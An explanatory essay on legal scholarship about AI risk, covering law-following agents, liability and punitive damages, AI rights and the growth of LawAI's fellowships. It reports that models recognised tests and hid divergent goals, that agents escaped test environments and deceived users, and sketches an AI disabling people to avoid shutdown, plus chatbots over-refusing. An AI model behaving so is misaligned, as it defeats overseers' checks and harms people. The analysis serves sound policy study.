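Some critics doubt that software can apply words such as "reasonable". One study discussed at the workshop offers some encouraging evidence. Jurors deciding whether someone had been negligent gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its costs and benefits, which is not what most scholars recommend, and language models did the same. Matching jurors doesn't make a model right, but courts already rely on jurors' judgement. Deciding how an AI agent should read a statute is harder. Most American law professors endorse several methods of interpretation at once, so a developer would have to decide which one prevails when they conflict.

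Laws also differ between countries. The hotel could be in Mexico, the guest in France, the servers in Virginia and the agent's developer in California. Kolt and his co-authors list all of these connections as possible grounds for choosing which law applies, and suggest starting from the rules courts already use for cross-border disputes. Those rules were made for disputes that arise one at a time, after something has gone wrong, whereas an agent needs to know which law applies before it acts, perhaps many times a second.

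The law is also incomplete, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a lower bound, to which developers can add other safeguards.

Perfect obedience can cause problems too. People resent strict enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators often write broad rules because they expect officials to use discretion. If software constantly enforced every data protection rule, rules that regulators rarely apply could suddenly become very expensive to follow. Some lawbreaking also helps improve the law. *Griswold v. Connecticut* reached the Supreme Court because Estelle Griswold and a doctor had broken the state's ban on contraception, which an agent that obeyed every statute would not have done. O'Keefe and his co-authors agree that agents shouldn't follow every law perfectly, but then someone has to decide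 which laws they may break, and a company has no obvious authority to do so.

The most serious political objection to law-following agents is that governments write the laws. In a dictatorship, such an agent would censor newspapers and report dissidents if the law required it. The argument from legitimacy depends on elections and independent courts, and it has little force without them. Even in a democracy, law-following agents would be better at stopping an illegal coup than at stopping a legislature from voting to give a president unlimited power. An AI henchman that simply obeyed the president would stop neither, so law-following agents are still an improvement. They may not be an improvement on human officials, some of whom would resign or refuse. This is a good reason to keep people in the army, the police and the courts, even if AI systems reliably follow the law.

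### Obeying only when someone is watching

All of this assumes that developers can make an agent care about the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't yet guarantee this. Nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably follow any set of rules, legal or otherwise. Developers can use the law to decide how a system should behave, but they still need a way to make it behave that way.

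A capable agent could also learn to obey the law only during tests. Kolt and his co-authors cite research in which models recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes concealed that their goals differed from their developers'. If an agent did this, a high score before deployment would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Developers can read an agent's written reasoning, look for warning signs inside the model and keep monitoring it while it works. They could also present the agent with the same temptation twice, once under obvious supervision and once with good reason to believe that nobody would check. If the hotel's agent told the truth about its rooms only when supervised, it would be a henchman, even if it scored well on a legal exam.

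## What do other legal scholars propose for catastrophic AI risk?

In March 2024, Arbel and colleagues, a group of eight law professors, published an agenda for AI safety law and invited other scholars to take it up. One of its 64 questions is who should be responsible for the harm when an AI agent breaks the law despite its training.

The agenda came out of an August 2023 workshop at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The participants agreed that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, for example through bioterrorism, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, and that lawyers could make a distinctive contribution. Company law has long included rules meant to stop managers from pursuing their own aims at the shareholders' expense, and making an AI system pursue the right goals is in some ways a similar problem. One difference is that managers, unlike AI systems, can lose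 their jobs or go to prison.

Ten of the questions are general, and the other 54 cover eleven fields, from tax to military law. Unlike LPP's founders, the eight professors didn't discuss how to decide which questions matter most.

Some of these questions now have at least partial answers. The authors asked whether frontier developers should have to disclose information, register or get a licence, and three states now require disclosure. They asked about export controls on AI, which federal officials used against a released model in June 2026. They also asked whether the government must pay compensation if it shuts down a dangerous model in an emergency, a question that the June case made more pressing. California has partly answered their question about harm by an AI system that no human was using. A 2025 statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to Ramakrishnan's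 *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Center for Law & AI Risk

The article also announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where legal scholars could discuss draft papers. Two of the eight authors run it. Peter Salib is its founder and executive co-director, according to the University of Houston's *Peter N. Salib* page, and Silicon Flatirons' *Yonathan Arbel* page lists Arbel as a co-director.

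Around the end of 2023, Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier, another of the eight, planned a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review, which would have given the subject some prestige among law professors. Manifund's *Funding a Consortium of Legal Scholars and Academics Doing AI Safety* shows that a donor recommended a grant, but the platform ran out of money before paying it. Arbel and Salib have also recruited in person. In September 2025 they gave an introductory talk at Harvard Law School, with time for questions about careers (announced on Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* page).

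These scholars are not fully independent of LawAI. Salib is a visiting senior fellow there, and he, Arbel and Frazier helped O'Keefe and colleagues write the report on its workshop. Their agreement with the institute is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from scholars with no ties to it. But they sometimes disagree with one another. In 2025 Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argued against him.

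### Why ordinary liability fails

Tort law lets people sue for most civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It deters carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause. For example, a driver who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to put the phone away. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has done the most to apply this idea to AI disasters. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem that most of the expected harm lies in disasters for which nobody could collect compensation.

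Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working, but the money to pay damages would run out in much smaller disasters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which covers 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as the amount insurers could feasibly cover. A company that killed a million people would owe $10 trillion, and most of the victims' families would get almost nothing.

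Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, making it ten times worse costs the company nothing more. Weil gave the example of a release with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion, and the release is a bad bet for humanity even without counting future people. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its expected financial loss is only $500,000.

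### Paying for the disaster in advance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk Weil gave in February 2026, lists the three parts of his remedy.

One proposal is strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay however good the cage was. LPP made a similar recommendation to the US Senate for certain AI harms, including malicious use of stolen models, according to the forum post *Some Underrated Reasons Why the AI Safety Community Should Reconsider Its Embrace of Strict Liability*.

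Another part is compulsory insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. Even a developer who thought the danger was imaginary would have to find an insurer willing to cover it.

The most original part of the proposal is its use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have gone much worse, the developer would also pay for the disaster that didn't happen. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

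This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of Weil's method. A developer releases an agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion of harm that no court could make the developer pay for. The developer also expects 32 smaller accidents that will reach court, each causing $5 million in damage.

| Type of accident | Number expected | How far preventing it also prevents the disaster | Punitive damages each | Punitive damages in total |
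| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent escapes its controls | 8 | Fully (1) | $100m | $800m |
| Agent deceives its user | 4 | Half as much (0.5) | $50m | $200m |
| Agent gives wrong medical advice | 20 | Not at all (0) | $0 | $0 |

The weights add up to 10 (8 × 1 plus 4 × 0.5), so each full unit accounts for $100 million of the $1 billion. Suppose a better control system would cost $300 million and halve the number of escapes, the number of deceptions and the chance of disaster. It would save the developer $530 million with punitive damages but only $30 million with ordinary damages, so with ordinary damages the developer wouldn't buy it.

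Without these weights, a developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents in ways that did nothing to prevent a large one. Weil acknowledged this danger in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, and said the formula should therefore put heavy weight on how closely the two risks are connected.

### Could courts do this?

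American courts would have to change a lot, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that could have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. But a statute couldn't remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be valid, and in the example an escape costs the developer 20 times the compensation.

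Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities after hearing experts who disagreed. If jurors thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, punitive damages for each escape would be $1 billion. Weil answered in the AXRP interview that juries can be very inaccurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because deterrence depends on the amount a developer expects to pay. This reasoning works better for a company that faces a hundred such trials than for one that faces two. Jurors who have just heard how a system failed may also tend to overestimate the danger.

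The method depends on small accidents coming first. If the developer in the example expected only a 10% chance of a single escape and no deceptions, that one escape would have to account for the whole $10 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if decision-makers expect few warnings. AI agents have since escaped their test environments, which suggests that at least one kind of warning isn't rare. But a system that behaved well until it could take control might give no warning.

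Insurers are supposed to supply the caution that some developers lack, but they face the same difficulty with pricing as in cybersecurity, a comparison that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff develop in a forthcoming article. Three other proposals try to deal with the shortage of money:

- *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) copies the law on nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for defined AI catastrophes, up to a cap that keeps the risk insurable.
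- *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government insure what private companies can't and charge developers according to their risk. The paper argues that a premium would tell developers more clearly what to fix than an occasional punitive award. It concedes that a government couldn't pay for extinction either.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies share the cost of one another's catastrophes, which would give each of them a reason to share safety tools with its rivals.

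The last scheme might also lead companies to make safety agreements, and the eight professors had already asked whether such agreements would break competition law.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful products. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI, and Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case, based on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. Catastrophic AI risk fits this test poorly, because developers can reduce the risk but nobody can fully insure it.

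The most detailed criticism comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, one of O'Keefe's co-authors on law-following AI. He prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. He imagines a chatbot that explains safe doses of a common medicine. A strictly liable developer would pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, but would earn almost nothing from the many people it helped, so it would probably make the chatbot refuse too often. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil suggests subsidies for AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reasons for refusing to answer a particular question.

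Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about what negligence can cover. Weil thinks courts will ask only whether the developer took the available precautions, and won't treat the decision to release a model as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan cites cases that go further. In 2014, for example, a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems to be right, at least about models that behave in obviously dangerous ways.

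His claim about bankruptcy is less convincing. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster, and gives the price and effect of three levels of safety. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus developer's own expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
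| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic ones. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer may owe nothing. This holds if a court accepts the advanced measures as reasonable care, since the developer would then spend $50 million instead of an expected total of $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive measures, the developer would still save money by taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

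Requiring insurance would help, but not enough to make the comprehensive measures the developer's cheapest option. If the law made the developer buy $20 billion of cover at a fair price, the advanced measures would be cheapest for it, at a total of $175 million. The comprehensive measures would become cheapest only if its insurance and assets together exceeded $37.5 billion, well above what insurers can provide according to either Weil or *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

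### Rules before release

Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence is enough either. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks these abilities are appearing and that prior regulation is urgent. He says the law should require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give officials or independent experts the power to check that they have done so before anyone gets hurt.

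His main reason is that lawsuits can punish honesty. A developer that finds a danger and records it creates evidence for a future plaintiff. One that offers its model only through its own servers can keep records of how people use it, and those records may show that the model helped with a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model's weights instead, the victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore favour the riskier release. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment might even rush to build something more dangerous, hoping to earn enough to survive.

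Legislators could fix some of this within tort law, for example by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had never hired independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough.

Weil objects that regulators don't know how to make AI safe. A rule can require useless precautions and miss important ones, and a licence is a yes-or-no decision by people who know less than the developer. He would prefer that a regulator set the amount of insurance each model needs, and that any new regulation preserve the right to sue. His objection is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It has less force against a duty to test models and show the results to an outsider, because officials can require that without knowing how to make them safe.

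Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin want the law to regulate AI systems themselves as well as particular uses of them, such as hiring or lending. Salib would let the government pause AI development instead of nationalising it, according to AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* page.

### Preparing for black swans

A tort claim requires a victim who can identify the cause of an injury. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans*, in the *Washington University Law Review*, is partly about harms that have no such victim. For example, AI systems might gradually distort public debate or weaken political institutions, and nobody could sue a single developer for that. Companies don't pay for this sort of harm, so they have little reason to prevent it. Kolt also thought that early regulatory proposals, including the EU's AI Act, concentrated on immediate risks.

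He compares the problem to pandemics, which governments have to prepare for before they know which virus will come. He proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of principles for regulating in advance of rare and extreme events.

Knowing what to prepare for is much harder with AI than with pandemics. Public health officials can stockpile masks because most dangerous respiratory viruses spread in similar ways, but a plan for AI-driven manipulation might be useless against an escaped AI agent. A regulator told to prepare for every extreme event also has no obvious stopping point. Preparation is most useful when it helps with several dangers at once, as better incident reporting probably would.

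### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because this would make people safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

Suppose people and a very capable AI system have different goals. People might want to shut it down, so it has a reason to disable them first, and since people know this, they have a reason to strike even earlier. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think trade could change it. These invented payoffs are the same for both sides:

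| What happens | Without trade | With trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides keep the peace | 3 | 6 |
| You attack and the other side doesn't | 4 | 4 |
| The other side attacks and you don't | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides attack | 1 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because its payoff is 6 instead of 4. But nobody makes long-term deals with a partner whose property anyone may take and whose contracts no court will enforce, so the AI system needs legal rights before trade can start. Law-following AI would instead start by giving AI systems legal duties.

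Even in the table, a side that expects an attack should still attack, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something AI systems want to buy. If an AI system could copy itself cheaply, it might gain more from taking the land and electricity people use than from buying anything they could sell, and the 4 in the table might become a 10. By then its property rights would have helped it grow rich. The proposal therefore looks most useful for systems about as capable as people, and much riskier for systems that are far more capable.

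Salib has continued this work, and has a book on AI rights forthcoming with Cambridge University Press.

### Is extinction a good basis for AI law?

Some legal scholars think work on AI law should start with problems other than catastrophic risk. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future. He warned that too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from problems such as unfair automated decisions, loss of privacy and lost jobs. He made that forecast five years before ChatGPT, so it deserves less weight now. His warning about distraction doesn't depend on the forecast, since a legislature that passes one AI bill a year and devotes it to extinction risk may leave people with no remedy when an algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit.

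Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), criticises the wider practice of treating AI's harms as risks to manage. She argues that risk regulation works best on harms that officials can measure, tends to fix technologies that sometimes shouldn't be used at all, and usually doesn't compensate the injured. Her article isn't mainly about extinction, but her criticism applies well to it, because extinction is extremely hard to measure and would leave nobody to compensate.

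The evidence is also thin. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate them from. This unreliability matters most for proposals that put the estimate into a formula. As with cost-benefit analysis, the result can depend on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and no expert could show a jury which was right.

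Weil replies that prescriptive rules need even more knowledge, since officials must judge both how large a risk is and what to do about it. The comparison is fair, but some rules don't need a precise estimate of the risk. A duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons makes sense whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The critics have a strong case against using extinction estimates to set damages, but their case against rules like this testing duty is much weaker.

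The eight professors' agenda largely avoids the problem. Arbel and colleagues define AI safety to include both short-term and long-term risks, and they make their case without mentioning extinction.

Lawsuits over present harms may also produce law that would matter in a catastrophe. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and Ramakrishnan reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases. In a case against OpenAI, the estate of a teenager named Adam Raine alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If a court decides how much testing OpenAI should reasonably have done before releasing that chatbot, it will also begin to define reasonable care for more dangerous models.

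## Did summer institutes and fellowships bring lawyers into the field?

Very few lawyers were working on catastrophic AI risk when LPP began, so it had to find and train more. It ran its first summer research fellowship in 2020 and added a conference and a residential course in 2022. Some participants now do this work for a living, but nobody has measured how many would have entered the field anyway.

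### A week in Oxford

The Legal Priorities Summer Institute took place in Oxford from 3 to 8 September 2022. According to the Legal Priorities Project's *Announcing the Legal Priorities Summer Institute!* (2022), the institute would introduce "altruistically-minded" law and policy students to work on problems that affect the long-term future. Recent graduates could also apply, and applicants didn't need to know about longtermism beforehand. LPP paid for travel, food and lodging, and gave participants $2,500 each if they attended everything and filled in an evaluation afterwards.

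According to *About LPSI*, a description of the programme, LPP wanted to bring students together from around the world, explain legal priorities research, discuss particular risks with experts and advocates, and help participants plan careers.

The programme covered most of LPP's early interests. The Legal Priorities Project's *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts* lists a talk by Goodwin Gibbins on catastrophic climate change and one by Laurens Prins on using lawsuits to limit biological risk. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan lawyer who had been one of LPP's first fellows, spoke about research on AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. The programme also included a panel on AI governance and a career-planning workshop led by an adviser from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement.

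LPP received 473 applications for the institute, 200 of them from the world's top 20 law schools. Of those 200 applicants, 94 were at Oxford, where the institute was held, which makes the figure less impressive. Only 29 of the 473 applicants were studying for a JD, the standard American law degree, so the institute was a poor way to recruit US lawyers, whom LPP would soon need most.

LPP designed the institute to reach people with less previous exposure to its ideas. It did much better at attracting such applicants than at selecting them. The second row and last column of this table are derived from LPP's figures.

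| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applicants | Participants | Share who got a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little or none | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More | 71 | 21 | 30% |
| All | 473 | 35 | 7.4% |

Applicants who already knew about longtermism were more than eight times as likely to get a place at LPP's week in Oxford. LPP may have had good reasons for this, since someone who has read about a subject can usually write a better application and may be more likely to stick with it. But only 14 of the 35 participants, who came from 18 countries, were newcomers. The other 21 already had some connection with longtermism, so the week can't have introduced them to it.

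The participants clearly enjoyed the institute, rating their likelihood of recommending it to a colleague with similar interests at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Because the stipend depended on completing the evaluation, LPP probably heard from almost everyone, including any who were disappointed. But participants answered right after a free week among people they liked, and other events have scored about as well, with 8.9 for a conference in Hamburg that June and 9.6 for LawAI's EU law fellowship in 2025. These scores suggest that the organisers are good at running events, but they don't help much in working out which events changed anyone's career.

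Four months later, LPP asked participants what good had come of the institute, and published seven of the answers. One person had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Another had joined a project on biological risk policy almost immediately, and a third had started a fellowship at LPP. A fourth had set up a working group on law and AI, described as "not directly AI safety" but a first step in introducing lawyers to the subject. Some results were smaller, such as meeting "a handful of people" who might become collaborators.

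Turning down a job is better evidence than a high score, because it means giving something up. But that participant hadn't yet found policy work, and LPP chose which answers to publish. LPP also acknowledged that it had had too few staff to keep in close touch with participants or the other applicants.

### From Oxford to Virginia

LPP called the institute a successful experiment and planned to run it again in 2023 for about 35 people. If that went well and LPP had more staff, it planned to host many more people in 2024. It doesn't seem to have run the institute in either year. LPP had the equivalent of only 1.1 full-time staff working on field-building in 2022, and it had paused most of its outreach after the Oxford event because they couldn't keep up.

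LawAI brought the format back in July 2025 with a five-day gathering at Airlie, Virginia. It expected about 80 people, according to its *Summer Institute on Law and AI*. LawAI planned the next one, a four-day event in July 2026, for about 90, according to *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*. LawAI lists the 2025 event among those it "launched" that year, so it apparently doesn't count the Oxford institute as the first in the series.

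The Oxford institute took students from anywhere in the world, whereas the Virginia one is for US lawyers, law students and academics. Its sessions deal with liability, insurance, export controls and the regulation of computing power, and participants can present their own papers. Speakers in 2025 included a former member of the National Security Council and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Jenner & Block, a big commercial law firm, publicised its two associates' part in the programme in *Steven Arango And Nikita Lalwani To Speak At Summer Institute* (2025), which suggests that it saw the event as good for its reputation.

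European lawyers have a separate four-day event, the Cambridge Forum on Law and AI. LawAI also planned its first summer school on law-following AI for 2026, aimed at early-career academics.

### The research fellowships

A fellowship is a larger commitment than a course. Fellows spend eight to ten weeks on a legal research project, supervised by a more senior researcher.

| Summer | Applicants | Fellows |
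| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 72 | 6 |
| 2021 | 148 | 15 |
| 2024 | 638 | Not published |
| 2025 | 4,971 | Not published |

LawAI's figure for 2025 is higher, at 6,089 applications, because it covers all seasonal fellowships. The other 1,118 applications were presumably for the first winter fellowship, which began in early 2026. From one summer to the next, applications rose nearly eightfold, less than the 9.5-fold increase LawAI advertised. That is still a large increase, but it measures demand for work in AI law, and LawAI may not have created much of that demand.

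The early fellows mostly chose their own topics, with mixed results for the field. José Villalobos studied whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk, and his research later informed LPP's work on biological risk. Another 2021 fellow, Colin Bradley, was a very good legal scholar but was not working on extinction. He placed two articles from his fellowship in the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, which are among the most prestigious American law reviews. One article is about whether the US Constitution requires electoral districts to be based on total population.

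LPP then decided that fellows should choose from a list drawn up by its staff and partner organisations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results. In 2023 it advertised the programme as a "Law & AI" fellowship.

The fellowship now has three tracks, matching the institute's US, EU and Legal Frontiers teams. Applicants don't need experience with AI, and the Legal Frontiers track also takes people from fields such as economics and computer science. The US track pays $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for fellows who move to Washington, according to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*. Fellows who move therefore receive $30,000 over ten weeks, enough for a young lawyer to consider the fellowship alongside a summer at a firm. Recruitment for next summer has begun, and LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)* gives a deadline of 29 January 2027.

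Julius Hattingh is a best-case example of the fellowship's effect. He was a Legal Frontiers fellow in 2025, months before he published his analysis of xAI's trade-secrets claim. He told LawAI he was "quite confident" that the fellowship had changed his career.

### Where the alumni went

The organisation has hired many of its alumni. Villalobos and Matthijs Maas both joined LPP after their 2021 fellowships. Maas is still at the institute, while Villalobos now leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. LPP lists Janna Tay among the programme alumni and former staff who started their own initiatives. She left private practice, became the institute's research manager and co-wrote *Law-Following AI*. The 2025 annual report profiles three former fellows, two of whom work for LawAI. The third, Henry Thompson,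 is an economist at the University of Mississippi. As a fellow, he used a simple model to argue that budgets and government sanctions could make an AI agent behave normally even if its goals were badly wrong.

Others went into government. LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship* lists the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute among former fellows' employers, but doesn't give the number of people who went to each. According to the annual report, two people from LawAI began work at the European AI Office in 2025, and three more were due to follow in 2026. Four of the five had been research scholars on LawAI's staff, and only one is described as a former summer fellow. These moves are better evidence that working at LawAI helps people join a regulator than that a ten-week fellowship does.

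Several former LPP participants and staff started their own programmes. After his 2020 fellowship, Abungu won grants for his work on longtermism and founded the ILINA fellowship in Nairobi. Renan Araújo, who studied constitutions for LPP, co-organised Condor Camp in Cusco, Peru, and Claudette Salinas co-organised an effective altruism fellowship in Mexico City.

The ILINA Program has lasted, and its coordinator is Cecil Abungu, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. He also lectures at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, according to *Cecil Abungu* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Topics in the program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include how existing legal standards could help prevent an AI catastrophe, and how to get governments in the Global South to worry more about it. ILINA may be the clearest case of the field growing beyond LPP, because it trains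 people whom LPP probably wouldn't have reached, in countries whose governments LawAI doesn't focus on.

LPP also paid students at ITAM, where Winter taught, about $1,500 a semester to run reading groups on longtermism and effective altruism. At least two organisers who had been new to longtermism later did paid work for effective altruism in Latin America. The groups were probably very good value for money, but they mainly brought people into effective altruism rather than into law.

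### Hamburg and the network

LPP had more success meeting established academics through a conference. Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg became interested in longtermism during his 2021 fellowship and helped LPP organise the Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law at the university in June 2022. LPP called it the first conference on the subject. Sixty-seven researchers applied, 25 of them professors or equivalent, and about 30 people attended.

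The talks ranged from competition law and AI chips to animal law, pandemics and the settlement of space. LPP later thought this range might have been too broad, and considered holding events on narrower topics such as the regulation of large language models.

Some papers from the forum appeared that August in an online symposium on Verfassungsblog. Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a rule called "in dubio pro futura", or "when in doubt, for the future", modelled on the rule that courts should acquit when in doubt. Eight months after the forum, one participant reported that two blog posts had become full papers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted a paper by Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky on using negative human rights (roughly, rights not to be interfered with) as a basis for AI safety. Another participant had added some longtermist ideas to a nearly finished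 PhD but hadn't fundamentally changed direction.

One unconvinced reader commented under Martínez and Winter's post that the law deals with the past, since a court has to piece together how something happened before it can judge it. The reader also doubted that future people would share today's values, and pointed to how quickly views of homosexuality and drugs had changed. This second objection has some force against laws meant to fix particular values in place, but much less against preventing extinction, since people have to survive to change their values.

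LPP tried to keep all these people in touch through the Law & Longtermism Network, a Slack group it launched in 2021. About 300 people had joined by the end of 2022, but membership was free and open to anyone interested, and LPP didn't publish how many took part in discussions. LawAI's annual report for 2025 doesn't mention the network.

### Would they have come anyway?

Suppose a law student reads about existential risk, decides to work on it, and applies to every relevant programme. One accepts her, and two years later she has a job at the European AI Office. She might have got the same job through another programme or by applying directly, but the programme that accepted her will count her as a success, and she may believe she got the job because of it.

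Most of the evidence for LPP's programmes comes from alumni describing their own careers. LPP selected them for their interest and ability, and nobody has followed a similar group who didn't get in, so the alumni might have entered the field anyway. The Oxford participants who already knew about longtermism were probably the most likely to do so. Someone like Sethi was less likely to, since an effective altruism conference would have been an unlikely project for a constitutional lawyer who had never encountered these ideas.

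LPP could have learned much more by using a lottery. For example, it could have picked the 70 strongest applicants in 2022, drawn lots for the 35 places, and checked in 2025 how many people in each group worked on catastrophic risk. A difference of 20 winners to 10 losers would be hard to attribute to chance, but with 14 to 10, nobody could tell whether the institute had helped. A lottery for one class of this size could therefore detect only a large effect.

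It would be a lot to ask LawAI to choose fellows by lottery, since it wants to train the best people it can find. But it now turns away thousands of applicants a year, so it could at least compare the fellows who only just got in with the applicants who only just missed out.

### Henry Manne's judges

There is much better evidence about an older attempt to change how lawyers think. In 1976, the legal scholar Henry Manne began running a two-week economics course for US federal judges. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided most of the funding. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, called the instruction "far more intense than the Florida sun". By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

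Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how the course affected judges' decisions. They looked only at judges who attended at some point, and used differences in the year they attended. Comparing attendees with judges who didn't attend would have been misleading, because judges who liked economics were probably keener to go.

If one judge took the course in 1980 and another on the same court took it in 1984, changes in the second judge's decisions between those years suggest how the first judge's decisions would have changed without the course. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade he had more applicants than places, so judges had only limited control over when they went. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the two judges would have heard similar ones.

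After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, which many scholars of law and economics had criticised. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Manne's curriculum didn't emphasise criminal law, but economists of the time often argued that harsher punishment deters crime. The increase for drug offences was smaller and could have been due to chance. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, liked to begin by arguing that drugs should be legalised.

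The study has weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already moving differently from their colleagues' in the three years before they attended, so the course may have attracted some judges who were already changing their minds. The increase in economic language also seems to have faded over time. Still, the researchers examined hundreds of thousands of decisions and found effects in two kinds of court, which makes the study far stronger evidence than any testimonial.

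So a short residential course can change what experienced lawyers do. Ash and colleagues suggest that Manne's course persuaded judges partly because economics is a general framework and its teachers had academic reputations to protect. LPP's institute was similar in some ways, since it too was free and intensive, had respected speakers, and taught a way of thinking that participants could apply to many areas of law.

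But the comparison is weak in several respects. Judges could use what Manne taught in their next case, whereas most Oxford participants were students who might not make an important legal decision for twenty years. Manne reached nearly half of a small and powerful profession, while LPP reached 35 people. Economics was also an established discipline with standard textbooks, whereas longtermism was a young and disputed moral view. The Virginia institute is closer to Manne's course in this last respect, because a sceptical lawyer can learn about liability and export controls without accepting any particular philosophy.

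The study also measured only influence on the judges. Whether they decided cases better depends on what one thinks of 1970s economics, and a course on AI risk could likewise be effective at teaching people something wrong.

### Did law schools take up the subject?

Manne's Law and Economics Center had university backing. It opened at the University of Miami in 1974 and later moved to Emory and then to George Mason. Manne taught law professors before he taught judges. LPP's founders seem to have wanted a similar university base, since they were considering a centre at a leading law school when they launched the project. No such centre appears in the institute's account of its own history, and the institute now calls itself an independent think tank.

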